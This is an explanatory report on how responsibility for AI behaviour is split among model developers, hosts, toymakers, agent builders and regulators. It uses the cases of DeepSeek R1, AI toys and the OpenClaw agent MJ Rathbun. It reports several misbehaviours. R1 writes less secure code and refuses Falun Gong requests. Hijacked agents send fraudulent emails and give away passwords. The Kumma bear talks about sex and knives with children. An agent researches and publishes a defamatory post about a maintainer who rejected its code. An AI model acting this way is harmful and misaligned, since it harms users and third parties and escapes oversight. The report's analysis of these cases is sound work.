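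Lawfare reports that 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt did not describe the system the code was for, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open-weight model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points.

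Each description produced 250 answers, so the gap is about 20 more vulnerable answers. With 121 descriptions, a few gaps of that size could appear by chance, so the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs, Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 several times to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 left severe security flaws every time. In one version, anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. The websites R1 built for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

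R1 also refused 45 per cent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one line. Because there was no external filter, the refusals must have come from the weights. R1 can therefore censor an answer after reasoning about it at length, which does not happen in the two forms of censorship that Naseh and colleagues counted.

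CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek taught R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected unrelated work. No experiment has tested this explanation. The 70-billion-parameter distilled version showed the same biases, often more strongly, even though distilled versions almost never censored answers to the political questions in *R1dacted*. A company could choose a distilled version because it answers political questions freely and still get less secure code for some customers.

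These tests show that the bias can affect the code an agent would write, but R1 was not working as an agent. It wrote each answer without running the code or correcting its mistakes. An agent that tested its own code might find some of the flaws, although a missing security check does not necessarily cause an error when the program runs.

### Hijacking attacks on DeepSeek agents

CAISI did test DeepSeek's models as agents, but for hijacking rather than political censorship. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Agents based on R1-0528, an updated version of R1, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated office,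 hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

NIST's announcement gives this ratio but not the underlying rates. Twelve times as likely could mean 12 per cent against 1 or 60 against 5, and the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email. The announcement does give rates for jailbreaking, in which the user tries to trick the model. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8 per cent. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the results don't reflect any protections in DeepSeek's own products.

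NIST published these results with a statement from the US Commerce Secretary that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, so the government had a political interest in them. But CAISI has since reported a much better result for another Chinese model. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software tailored new attacks to each model, they worked on GLM-5.2 sooner than on closed American models but later than on other open-weight models.

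In that last comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' outer safeguards switched on, but GLM-5.2 with only the protection in its weights. This is fair for a company that plans to download GLM-5.2 and add nothing, but not for one that would add its own safeguards. Neither test measured political bias. An easily hijacked agent will follow an attacker's instructions regardless of their political content.

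### The same weights on different servers

Most firms that use a large open-weight model rent access from a host instead of running it themselves. Each host chooses the settings, any extra instructions and any filters. It may also quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory and computing time.

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it used a quantised version because Z.ai, the developer, appeared to offer the same one to its own users. To check for mistakes, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt from Z.ai that specified the format of each answer. NIST warns that Z.ai's API or another host could give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

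The host's country may matter most for political censorship. A company in China can face penalties for what its service displays, so it has a reason to add a filter even when the model already censors itself. A host elsewhere can leave out the filter but still receives any censorship trained into the weights. For example, the China Media Project reported that the Indian government had announced in early 2025 that it would run DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. This would avoid DeepSeek's filter but not the censorship that DeepSeek had trained into R1.

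None of these studies asked R1 the same questions on several hosts, so they do not show how much the choice of host changes its answers. Ko tested all 17 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies' servers, and counted some error messages as censorship. His scores could therefore reflect a host's filtering as well as the model's own bias. A firm that finds R1 acceptable on one host should repeat its tests before moving to another.

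### Who can correct a published model

DeepSeek can publish a corrected model, but it cannot recall copies of the old one. It also has little reason to remove a bias that helps it comply with Chinese law. In December 2025, NIST described R1-0528, DeepSeek's update to R1, as the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested, so a firm that switched to it from R1 might have made the censorship worse.

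Anyone who holds the weights can try to correct their own copy, as Perplexity did, but retraining a model with 671 billion parameters takes more computing power and expertise than most small firms have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research showing that well-meant retraining can weaken a model's safety training without standard tests detecting it. A firm that retrains R1 therefore needs to test the model again. Under EU law, a large enough change can also make that firm the provider of a new model.

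A builder that uses R1 through an API can test it on the questions its customers are likely to ask, add its own checks, or switch to another model or host. The furniture shop that uses the builder's product has even fewer options and would probably never notice the censorship, since few of its customers would ask about political topics such as Taiwan.

The host is often in the best position to act once the weights are public. It can replace R1 with a retrained version for all its customers and tell them which version and filters it uses. But it does not know what each builder uses the model for, such as making a translation tool or writing software for a Tibetan charity. If the law required only the host to test R1, the insecure code could easily go unnoticed, so the builder should also have to test the model for its own use.

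## Children's toys built on models closed to children

The same answer can be helpful in one product and dangerous in another. An adult who asks a chatbot how to light a match should get a clear explanation, but a four-year-old who asks a teddy bear should not. The toymaker knows that children will talk to the model, but the developer may not.

Several AI companies keep young children off their own chatbots but let toymakers, who are then the system builders, use their models through an API. The toy picks up the child's speech, sends it over the internet to the model and speaks the reply.

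### PIRG's tests of the Kumma bear

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), an American consumer group, publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys. For the November 2025 edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots inside. One could not stay connected to the internet, so they tested the other three. They asked these toys about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, both in short exchanges and in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

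| Toy | Language model | Dangerous objects | Mature topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default; the owner could choose others | Gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex in explicit detail |
| Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's Grok) | Not stated; the privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity | Refused most questions, but gave a place for plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
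| Miko 3, a small robot | Unclear | Refused most questions, but gave places for plastic bags and matches | Could not sustain a long conversation |

In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give a little information about a mature topic and then change the subject. In longer ones, it went into more and more sexual detail and raised ideas the researchers had not mentioned. It gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match after they switched it to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Kumma therefore gave unsuitable answers with models from two developers.

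Part of the fault probably lay in GPT-4o itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". But a toymaker can design around this weakness. Miko 3 kept little or nothing from earlier prompts, so nobody could lead it step by step towards a forbidden topic.

Curio's rocket stayed within its limits even in longer conversations. If it was using a model similar to Kumma's, the two companies' instructions and filters would explain much of the difference between the toys, but Curio did not name its model. Asking GPT-4o the same questions outside the bear would have helped separate the model's contribution from FoloToy's, but Murray and colleagues did not do this.

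They acknowledge that the toys' answers varied between tries and that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex as the adult testers did. The directions to knives are more worrying in this respect, because the testers got them by asking only one plain question.

### The bear's withdrawal and return

PIRG released the report on November 13, 2025. The next day, it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy took all its AI toys off sale, and The National (2025) reported that the company changed the bear after an internal safety audit. Kumma was back on sale within a month of the report. PIRG retested the bear and found it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual,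 dangerous topics with kids*.

The repair seems to have lasted. When PIRG retested Kumma for its November 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy could not retrain GPT-4o, so it must have changed the bear's instructions or filters, switched to another model, or done both.

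In March 2026, FoloToy still advertised access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that its ban on the company remained in place. Landymore gives three possible explanations in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*: the advertising may have been false, FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name, or it may have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI could close a new account if it recognised the customer, but it could not switch off a downloaded model.

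Suspension is also a limited remedy for a toy that can run on several companies' models. OpenAI's decision did not affect Kumma's access to Mistral Large, which had produced the match instructions. Only FoloToy could correct the bear's behaviour across every model it offered.

Other toymakers have been less successful. PIRG found in 2025 that a plastic bunny made by Alilo and marketed for children as young as three gave sexually explicit answers. Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, the bunny still gave such answers and also suggested where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives. Both toys' safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on, as PIRG had also found with Kumma.

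### Sign-up checks for developers

After the Kumma case, PIRG examined how easily a toymaker could get access to a leading model. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG's March 2026 study, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, identified more than 20 toys said to run on OpenAI's models. Landymore reports that at least five others use Google's Gemini, according to the toys themselves or their sellers. These figures rest largely on companies' claims about their products, which can be unreliable, as the doubt over FoloToy's use of GPT-5.1 shows.

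PIRG also signed up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

*Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in less than 15 minutes each. Anthropic's extra questions did not prevent PIRG from building the chatbot. The experiment tested only access, and PIRG did not put a toy on sale, so it does not show whether the companies would have noticed the product once children were using it.

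### The duty that OpenAI passes to toymakers

According to PIRG's March study, OpenAI, Meta and xAI barred children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic required users to be at least 18. But OpenAI allowed developers to use its models in children's products and made them responsible for keeping those products safe. Google prohibited developers from using its AI in products intended for minors, yet some toys were advertised as running on Gemini, which suggests that either the advertising was wrong or Google had failed to enforce its rule.

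OpenAI's usage policies, as Murray and colleagues quoted them in 2025, required companies deploying its models to "keep minors safe" and to ensure that the models did not expose minors to "age-inappropriate content, such as graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content".

Under this duty, the toymaker must achieve a set result but can largely choose how. OpenAI supplied some tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use them. Because the duty is contractual, OpenAI can suspend FoloToy's account for breaking it, but a parent who bought the bear generally could not enforce it.

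OpenAI also told PIRG in 2025 that no users under 13 were allowed to use any of its models. Taken literally, this would rule out a toy like Curio's rocket, which is marketed for ages 3 to 12, if it runs on an OpenAI model. Yet Landymore reports that OpenAI let several children's toymakers use its technology. OpenAI may count the toymaker, which holds the account, as the user, in which case the age limit would not protect a child who reaches the model through a toy.

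There is a reasonable case for giving the toymaker this duty, since it chooses the age range, writes the bear's instructions and can test the finished toy. Kumma's later results also suggest that toymakers can correct serious faults without access to the model's weights. But the duty offers little protection if the supplier accepts any toymaker that can pay and does not check whether it has fulfilled the duty.

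### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI replied to the March study that its rules "apply to every developer using our API". It said it takes action against developers who break them and runs classifiers to help protect minors.

PIRG's testers found the fault in Kumma, a bear running on GPT-4o, by holding explicit conversations with it for up to an hour. OpenAI announced no action until PIRG had published its findings, then cut off access within about a day. So OpenAI could act quickly once it knew about a problem, but its monitoring had not led it to stop this one. This case doesn't show how often the monitoring works, because developers that OpenAI catches by itself may never make the news.

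A classifier probably has difficulty detecting violations because it analyses only text. A frank answer about sex may be acceptable in a product for adults, so OpenAI may need to know that the customer makes a toy before it can recognise a violation. R.J. Cross, who worked on both PIRG studies, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children. Asking developers at sign-up would provide one. Some could lie, but the company could test the declared toys and apply stricter filters to the accounts behind them.

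### Pressure on toymakers and retailers

Murray and colleagues explain that American law requires a third party to test and certify that products designed for children of 12 or under meet standards on physical hazards such as lead and small parts. After Kumma's withdrawal, Cross told CNN that AI toys were "still practically unregulated" when it came to their conversations.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies that make digital products for children, including these toys, to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. The law protects what a toy records a child saying, but it sets no standards for the toy's replies. Murray and colleagues were able to start talking to Kumma without giving that consent.

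On March 12, 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. They supported its existing inquiry into AI companions and urged it to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked it to investigate whether Mattel, the maker of Barbie, and other toy companies were marketing age-inappropriate toys to parents (Office of Senator Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). The letter created no legal duty, and this request concerned how toy companies market their products more than how AI companies vet their customers.

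Campaigners have also turned to retailers. On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, many promoted for children as young as three but with age settings of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires third-party sellers to comply with the law. Like OpenAI, it sets a rule and expects the firms using its service to follow it. Two days later, Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had moved to pull two of the toys that PIRG had tested.

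### California's ban on chatbot toys

California has gone further than the senators' letter by passing a ban on selling these toys. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 867, on September 10, 2026, after the state Senate had passed it unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. The ban runs from January 1, 2027 to the start of 2031, so the toys are still legal to sell there in December 2026. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill, describes it as a pause that gives lawmakers time to write safety rules.

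The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possessing one with intent to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. The ban is enforceable through civil suits, in which a court can order a company to stop and to pay damages and legal fees, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026).

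These prohibitions apply to companies that make or sell toys, so their wording appears not to cover a model developer that only supplies an API. California's existing rules for companion chatbots, such as the requirement to tell minors that they are talking to AI, likewise apply to whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users.

The ban's scope will depend on two definitions. A toy is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), referred to products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for under-18s. Including marketing matters for toys like those on Amazon, because a seller that advertises a toy bunny for three-year-olds cannot easily escape the ban by setting the toy's age limit at 16.

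The definition of a companion chatbot is more open to argument. It covers systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. A toymaker might remove a toy's memory and argue that the toy no longer qualifies. Miko 3 already remembered very little when PIRG tested it, although its maker advertised it as a child's "new best friend".

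Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban applies regardless of a manufacturer's safeguards and could discourage investment in making such toys safer. Kumma partly supports this objection, because California will ban it despite its much better results in 2026. But Alilo had a year to fix its bunny and failed, and parents have no official test to show them which of the two toys is safer.

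Developmental experts quoted by Murray and colleagues also worry that artificial friends could interfere with young children's relationships, and content filters do not address this risk. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if she left, it answered that it would be "very sad", a reply that a filter for sex or violence would not catch. A requirement to block dangerous information would not address the risk either, but a ban on companion toys does.

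Other states may follow with different rules. In June 2026, two New York bills on companion chatbots in toys were awaiting floor votes, according to The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026). The association, which represents American toymakers, also counted at least ten states that had passed broader laws on companion chatbots or similar technology that year. A toymaker selling nationwide may therefore have to adapt the same bear to different states' rules, even if the model behind it doesn't change.

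## Agents assembled from several suppliers' parts

FoloToy chose the models for its bear and sold the finished toy under its own name, so parents knew which company to complain to. Some agents have no such company, because the user assembles them from parts made by suppliers that may never have heard of one another.

### Four parts and what their suppliers can see

Suppose the customer with the cracked sofa wants an agent to pursue her refund. She downloads an open-source scaffold to her laptop and pastes in an API key, a code that lets the program send requests to a model company at her expense. She adds a tool that connects to her email. Finally, she sets the permissions so that the agent can read her inbox and send messages without asking her first.

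The scaffold builds a prompt from the customer's goal, its standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of tools. It sends this to the model, which might return a request to search the inbox for "sofa". The scaffold checks that the customer has allowed this, runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. It repeats these steps until the model returns a message that the job is done. If the agent sends the shop a threatening letter, the model wrote it, but the customer allowed the agent to send letters she had not read.

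| Part | Who supplies it | What the supplier can see while the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model, through an API | The model's developer or another host | Each prompt and answer, including any emails quoted in them; not the requests that go to another company's model |
| Scaffold | An open-source project | Usually nothing, unless the program sends usage data back |
| Tools | An email company or website; authors of add-ons | The service sees the requests it receives, but not the goal behind them; the author of a downloaded add-on may see nothing |
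| Permissions | The user | Potentially everything, if she keeps the logs and reads them |

The scaffold's developers see the least, yet the model reads their instructions at every step. *The Quiet Bundling*, a study of coding agents, suggests how much this can matter. In its experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's own software kit in over 80 per cent of tasks inside Anthropic's coding program, but in only 22 per cent through the bare API.

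### The AI Agent Index

Companies also build agents on other companies' models and sell them as finished products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) recorded what the makers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by December 31, 2025. Nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers that ran their own models. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

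A fault in one of those three model families could therefore appear in many agents at once. The concentration also lets evaluators focus on a handful of models. But as the scaffold experiments showed, a model's test results may not hold inside an agent, and few companies had published tests of the whole agent.

Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from companies that had trained the underlying model themselves rather than building on another company's.

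These figures measure disclosure, not safety. The researchers used public documents and did not test the agents, so a company may have run careful tests and kept the results private. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Still, nine of the agents had published scores for task performance, which suggests that some companies were more willing to publish evidence of ability than of safety.

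HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents from templates. It runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the program around them, and customers fill in the instructions and decide which actions need a person's approval. One company may find it hard to test the whole system, because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and its customers cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot commissioned a security test but published neither the method nor the results.

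Even when one company controls most of an agent's parts, its own tests may not predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. After Anthropic improved the model and added better oversight tools, the agent performed much better in the company's own offices. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

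### An attack on a software maintainer

OpenClaw, which is not in the Index, is a free, open-source agent program that people run on their own computers with models of their choice. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language.

The dispute began on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers review proposed changes to the code. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case that week, the agent proposed a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, so Shambaugh closed the proposal.

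The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him. The post presented invented details as facts and claimed that he had rejected the code out of prejudice and insecurity. The agent later published an apology.

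404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that the information available at first could not show whether an agent had acted alone or a person was pretending to be one. Shambaugh then analysed the account's public activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. One person could not easily have typed all of that, but an operator could still have told the agent to write the post.

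The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

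The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, a text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be cruel to people. None of it resembled a jailbreak. OpenClaw's standard version of the file contains text inviting the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The agent might have picked up some of them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where it had spent time.

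Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent. These are one person's judgements, and much of the evidence for the first explanation comes from the operator, who had a reason to play down their part. The statement and the file could both be false. The speed of the research and writing is better evidence of automation, but it fits the second explanation just as well.

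Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. He does not identify the model that wrote the post. The operator had switched between several models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

### Who could have prevented the attack

The operator had the most control. They chose the models, gave the agent its accounts and let it publish without review. Requiring human approval for each post would probably have stopped the attack, unless the operator wanted it published. The operator said they heard about the angry reaction, told the agent only that it "should act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. They later disclosed the configuration but not their name, so Shambaugh still had nobody to hold responsible.

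OpenClaw's developers controlled the program's defaults. They could have required approval before an agent published anything about a named person or changed its own personality file. The standard file is public, so outsiders can compare it with Rathbun's. But the developers could not see the copy running Rathbun or switch it off, and an operator can remove a safeguard from open-source code. Amplifying's *OpenClaw* reports that a non-profit foundation now runs the project. The foundation can change the defaults for new versions but has no more control over existing copies than the developers had.

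GitHub was the most important tool supplier, since the agent used GitHub's command-line program to propose code, post comments and publish its blog. GitHub could see those actions and suspend the account, but it had no access to the agent's prompts or personality file. It hosts millions of discussions and could hardly have foreseen this post. Shambaugh used GitHub's public activity records to build his timeline. After he asked the operator to shut the agent down, the account went inactive, and he asked GitHub to preserve it as evidence.

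Add-on developers may bear some responsibility in other cases, though nothing in Shambaugh's account connects an add-on to this attack. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a security review in which more than 90 per cent of the most popular add-ons on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, failed. An operator who installs such an add-on may be giving a stranger's code the same permissions as the agent.

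The model developers controlled how readily their models would write such a post. If the operator's account is true, a fairly mild description of a stubborn programmer was enough to produce a personal attack, which suggests a weakness in at least one model's training. That model's developer could have seen the prompts sent to its own API, but perhaps not the earlier steps handled by competitors' models. Because the model is unidentified, nobody can ask the right company to investigate.

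The leading companies' models still work with OpenClaw. By July 2026, the program had added support for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and a way to pass work to Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Amplifying. A model company could suspend an operator whose agent harassed someone, but the operator could still use other companies' models, as with FoloToy's bear.

### Provenance records

A provenance record would show which parts of an agent contributed to each step, and who supplied them. For Rathbun, it might list the model and version behind each answer, every change to SOUL.md, each use of a tool and the permission that allowed it. Hu and colleagues want developers to build such records into agents from the start. They would use the records to stop an agent before it does damage, and to divide responsibility if it does.

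They define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

κ = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | the same events without that party's relevant decisions)

Suppose investigators could restart Rathbun many times from the moment Shambaugh closed its proposal, and it published an attack in 30 per cent of the runs. If the rate fell to 2 per cent with OpenClaw's standard personality file, the operator's contribution would be 0.28, provided the operator wrote the changes to that file. If the rate were 5 per cent with Rathbun's own file but another company's model, the contribution of the first model's developer would be 0.25.

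Under the next test, foreseeability, a party bears responsibility only if a reasonably informed actor in its position should have anticipated the harm, so a supplier cannot avoid responsibility by failing to look for problems. Hu and colleagues then make each remaining party's share proportional to its contribution. They assign any responsibility left over to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

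The score's weakness is that it depends on which replacement model investigators choose. An agent cannot run without a model, so they have to replace the model instead of removing it. If they chose a replacement that attacked in 28 per cent of runs, the developer's contribution would drop from 0.25 to 0.02, although its own model had not changed. Under the definition, investigators must keep the part's role and hold other conditions fixed "where meaningful", but they still have to choose between an average model and the safest one available. To justify that choice, they need a legal or moral argument about what the developer should have supplied.

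Measuring each supplier's contribution is also difficult when the parts interact. In the example, the two contributions add up to 0.53, although the total risk was only 0.30, because the attack usually needed both the combative file and the compliant model. If the file and an add-on each contained an instruction strong enough to produce the attack alone, removing either one would change nothing, so both suppliers would score zero. Hu and colleagues promise that a system's complexity will not let anyone escape responsibility for a real contribution, but their formula would let both suppliers escape it in this case.

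The formula also does not determine how much responsibility goes to institutions. In the example, the operator and developer could receive 53 and 47 per cent, or 26 and 24 per cent with the other half going to institutions. Both divisions add up to 100 per cent and keep the required proportion between operator and developer.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that κ is a "theoretical anchor" that nobody can observe directly. In their experiments, they trained monitoring programs on records of agents doing tasks such as web navigation and customer service, to predict from the steps so far whether the agent was about to fail. The monitors did much better than chance, so they might help someone interrupt an agent in time. But these predictions do not measure κ, since a step that predicts failure may not have caused it, and an agent that fails at its task has not necessarily harmed anyone.

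In one example, the monitor treated a misdirected web search as a warning sign, and Hu and colleagues attributed it to the add-on's developer for not limiting what the agent could search for. They did not rerun the task with a different add-on to see whether the failure would disappear. The experiments on scaffolds and on Grok's instructions came closer to a causal test because the researchers changed one part and ran the system again.

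Hu and colleagues want tests of every combination of parts that might run together, which would be impractical to do for every agent before release. An agent with 20 optional add-ons has more than a million possible combinations, even before anyone changes the model. Investigators could more realistically rerun an agent after a serious incident, if someone had kept the records and the model version was still available.

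Records would be useful even without a score. If Shambaugh had known which model wrote the post, he could have reported it to the company that trained it. The editing history of SOUL.md could have shown whether the operator or the agent added "Don't stand down". But the operator ran Rathbun on a private virtual machine and could have altered or deleted any record kept there, so an investigator would also need records from the model companies and GitHub. Keeping more records also carries a risk, since an agent's logs may contain its user's emails and passwords.

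Tracing an agent to its operator is a separate problem. Shambaugh calls for rules that would make agents identifiable and their operators liable, and would require platforms to enforce this. Among the 30 agents in the Index, only ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Six agents made their requests look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. OpenAI can sign ChatGPT Agent's requests because it runs the agent on its own servers, but no such company runs a copy of OpenClaw on somebody's computer. GitHub could instead ask people who open accounts for agents to identify themselves, and keep their names private unless a court ordered it to disclose them.

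## How the EU AI Act divides duties along the chain

Every part of the agent MJ Rathbun had a supplier, but nobody was accountable for the whole agent. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a firm's duties depend on its role in the supply chain. Its role depends on what it does with a model or system, and one firm can have several roles.

### Three roles and their duties

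A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and its provider is whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. The provider must prepare technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model and publish a summary of the training data, as Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) explain in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*. It also needs a policy for complying with copyright law.

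Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and a fault in one could cause serious harm across the many products that rely on it. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). The provider must test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

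The provider of an AI system offers a product under its own name, and its duties depend mostly on what the product is for. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, the next tier down, include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For most other systems, the main duty is to disclose the use of AI, for example by telling people they are talking to a machine.

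The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

The furniture shop's assistant is not high-risk. Its builder must make sure customers know they are talking to AI, and both firms must help their staff understand AI. But the Act did not require the builder or the shop to check that the assistant gave the right returns period.

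### One model sold in four ways

The table shows who has each set of duties when people reach the same model by different routes.

| Access mode | Model duties | System duties | Deployer duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot | Developer | Developer | A business that uses the chatbot for its work |
| API, inside another firm's product | Developer | The firm that builds the product | The business that uses the product, such as the furniture shop |
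| Agent program | The developer of each model that the agent calls | The company that offers the agent under its own name; possibly the user, if she assembled it | The business that runs the agent; nobody, if a private person runs it for personal purposes |
| Downloaded weights | The developer that published them; also a firm that retrains them on a very large scale | Whoever builds a system on a copy | The business that uses that system |

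A company that sells its own model as a chatbot has the provider duties for both the model and the system. When another firm builds the product, the developer keeps the model duties and that firm takes on the system duties, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The developer can avoid the model duties by explicitly excluding distribution in the EU.

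Developers of open-weight models can skip some of the documentation if they release the models under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or models a company makes money from, for example by charging for commercial use, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains.

The Act gives no separate role to a host that only runs another company's model, even though the host is often best placed to correct an open-weight model such as R1. A host has duties only if it also does something else, such as selling its own chatbot.

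The table also shows why the Act would have done little about Rathbun. If the operator was a private person running a personal experiment, they had no deployer duties. They might count as the system's provider, since the Act also covers people who put a system into service for their own use. But the agent's task, fixing scientific software, was not high-risk.

The access mode can also determine which regulator is in charge. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems, as well as outside businesses that use the company's products. If an employer used a hiring tool that OpenAI had built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the employer.

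### When a user becomes a provider

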